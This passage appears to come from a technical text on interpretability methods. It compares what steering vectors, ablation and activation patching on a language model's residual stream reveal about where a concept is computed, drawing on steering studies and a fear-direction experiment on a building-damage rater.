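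Every Qwen3 model that Wu and colleagues tuned in this way steered best at about 80% of its depth, later than any of Wang and colleagues' models. The outcome measures may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues measured the log-probability of words that name the concept, which a vector added at a late layer can raise almost directly through the unembedding. Wang and colleagues rated the tone of passages up to 80 tokens long, and an edit has to influence many word choices to change that tone.

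### Computed here or used here

In the restaurant model, layer 6 computes the verdict at the full stop and layer 24 copies it to the answer position. Three interventions at the full stop would have these effects on the answer:

| Intervention | After layers 1–5 | After layers 6–23 | After layer 24 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the opposite verdict's vector | Flips it | Flips it | No effect |
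| Remove the verdict's direction | No effect | Reduces it to guessing | No effect |
| Patch in the vector from an opposite review | No effect | Flips it | No effect |

Steering can't show that the computation happens at layer 6, because a vector added at layer 2 stays in the stream until layer 24 uses it. It can only show the layer by which the information must be present. Ablation and patching can also show where the verdict first appears at that token, because they have no effect before layer 6. In a real model, though, the verdict could have been copied from an earlier token.

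Even a large steering effect doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) took a fear direction from photographs showing no structural damage and added it to a vision-language model that rates buildings after earthquakes. This raised the number of unsafe buildings the model labelled unsafe from 10 to 28 out of 37. Random and happiness directions of the same length had no significant effect. But the fear direction only made the model call buildings unsafe on less evidence, without making it better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. Nothing in the experiment implies that the model's ordinary ratings involve fear.

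Zhou also found neurons whose suppression impaired the model's ability to recognise fear in photographs, but these neurons carried none of the effect on the building ratings. Wu and colleagues report a similar result for the neurons most selective for a concept. Forcing one of these neurons to stay active damaged the text without introducing the concept, whereas the mean-difference vector introduced it.

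Ablation comes closer to testing normal use, because it removes something the model put there. But the model can repair what was removed, as with the sycophantic personas, so a null result after ablating one layer at one token is weak evidence. Patching inserts a vector that comes from a real text, which is an advantage. But a whole vector also carries everything else encoded at that position, which is why swapping complete states in reasoning texts changed the next name so easily. Patching one position also leaves the others unchanged, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments it did not reproduce the full effect of rewording the question.

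When researchers apply any of the three interventions to the residual stream, they change the input of every later layer. The model loses the answer when they remove the verdict after layer 10, so some later layer uses the verdict, but not necessarily layer 11. To test layer 24 itself, they would remove the verdict only from the copy of the stream that its attention block reads. To test whether layer 6 computes the verdict, they would remove the verdict's direction from that layer's own output and check whether it is present at layer 23. If it is, another block can also produce it.
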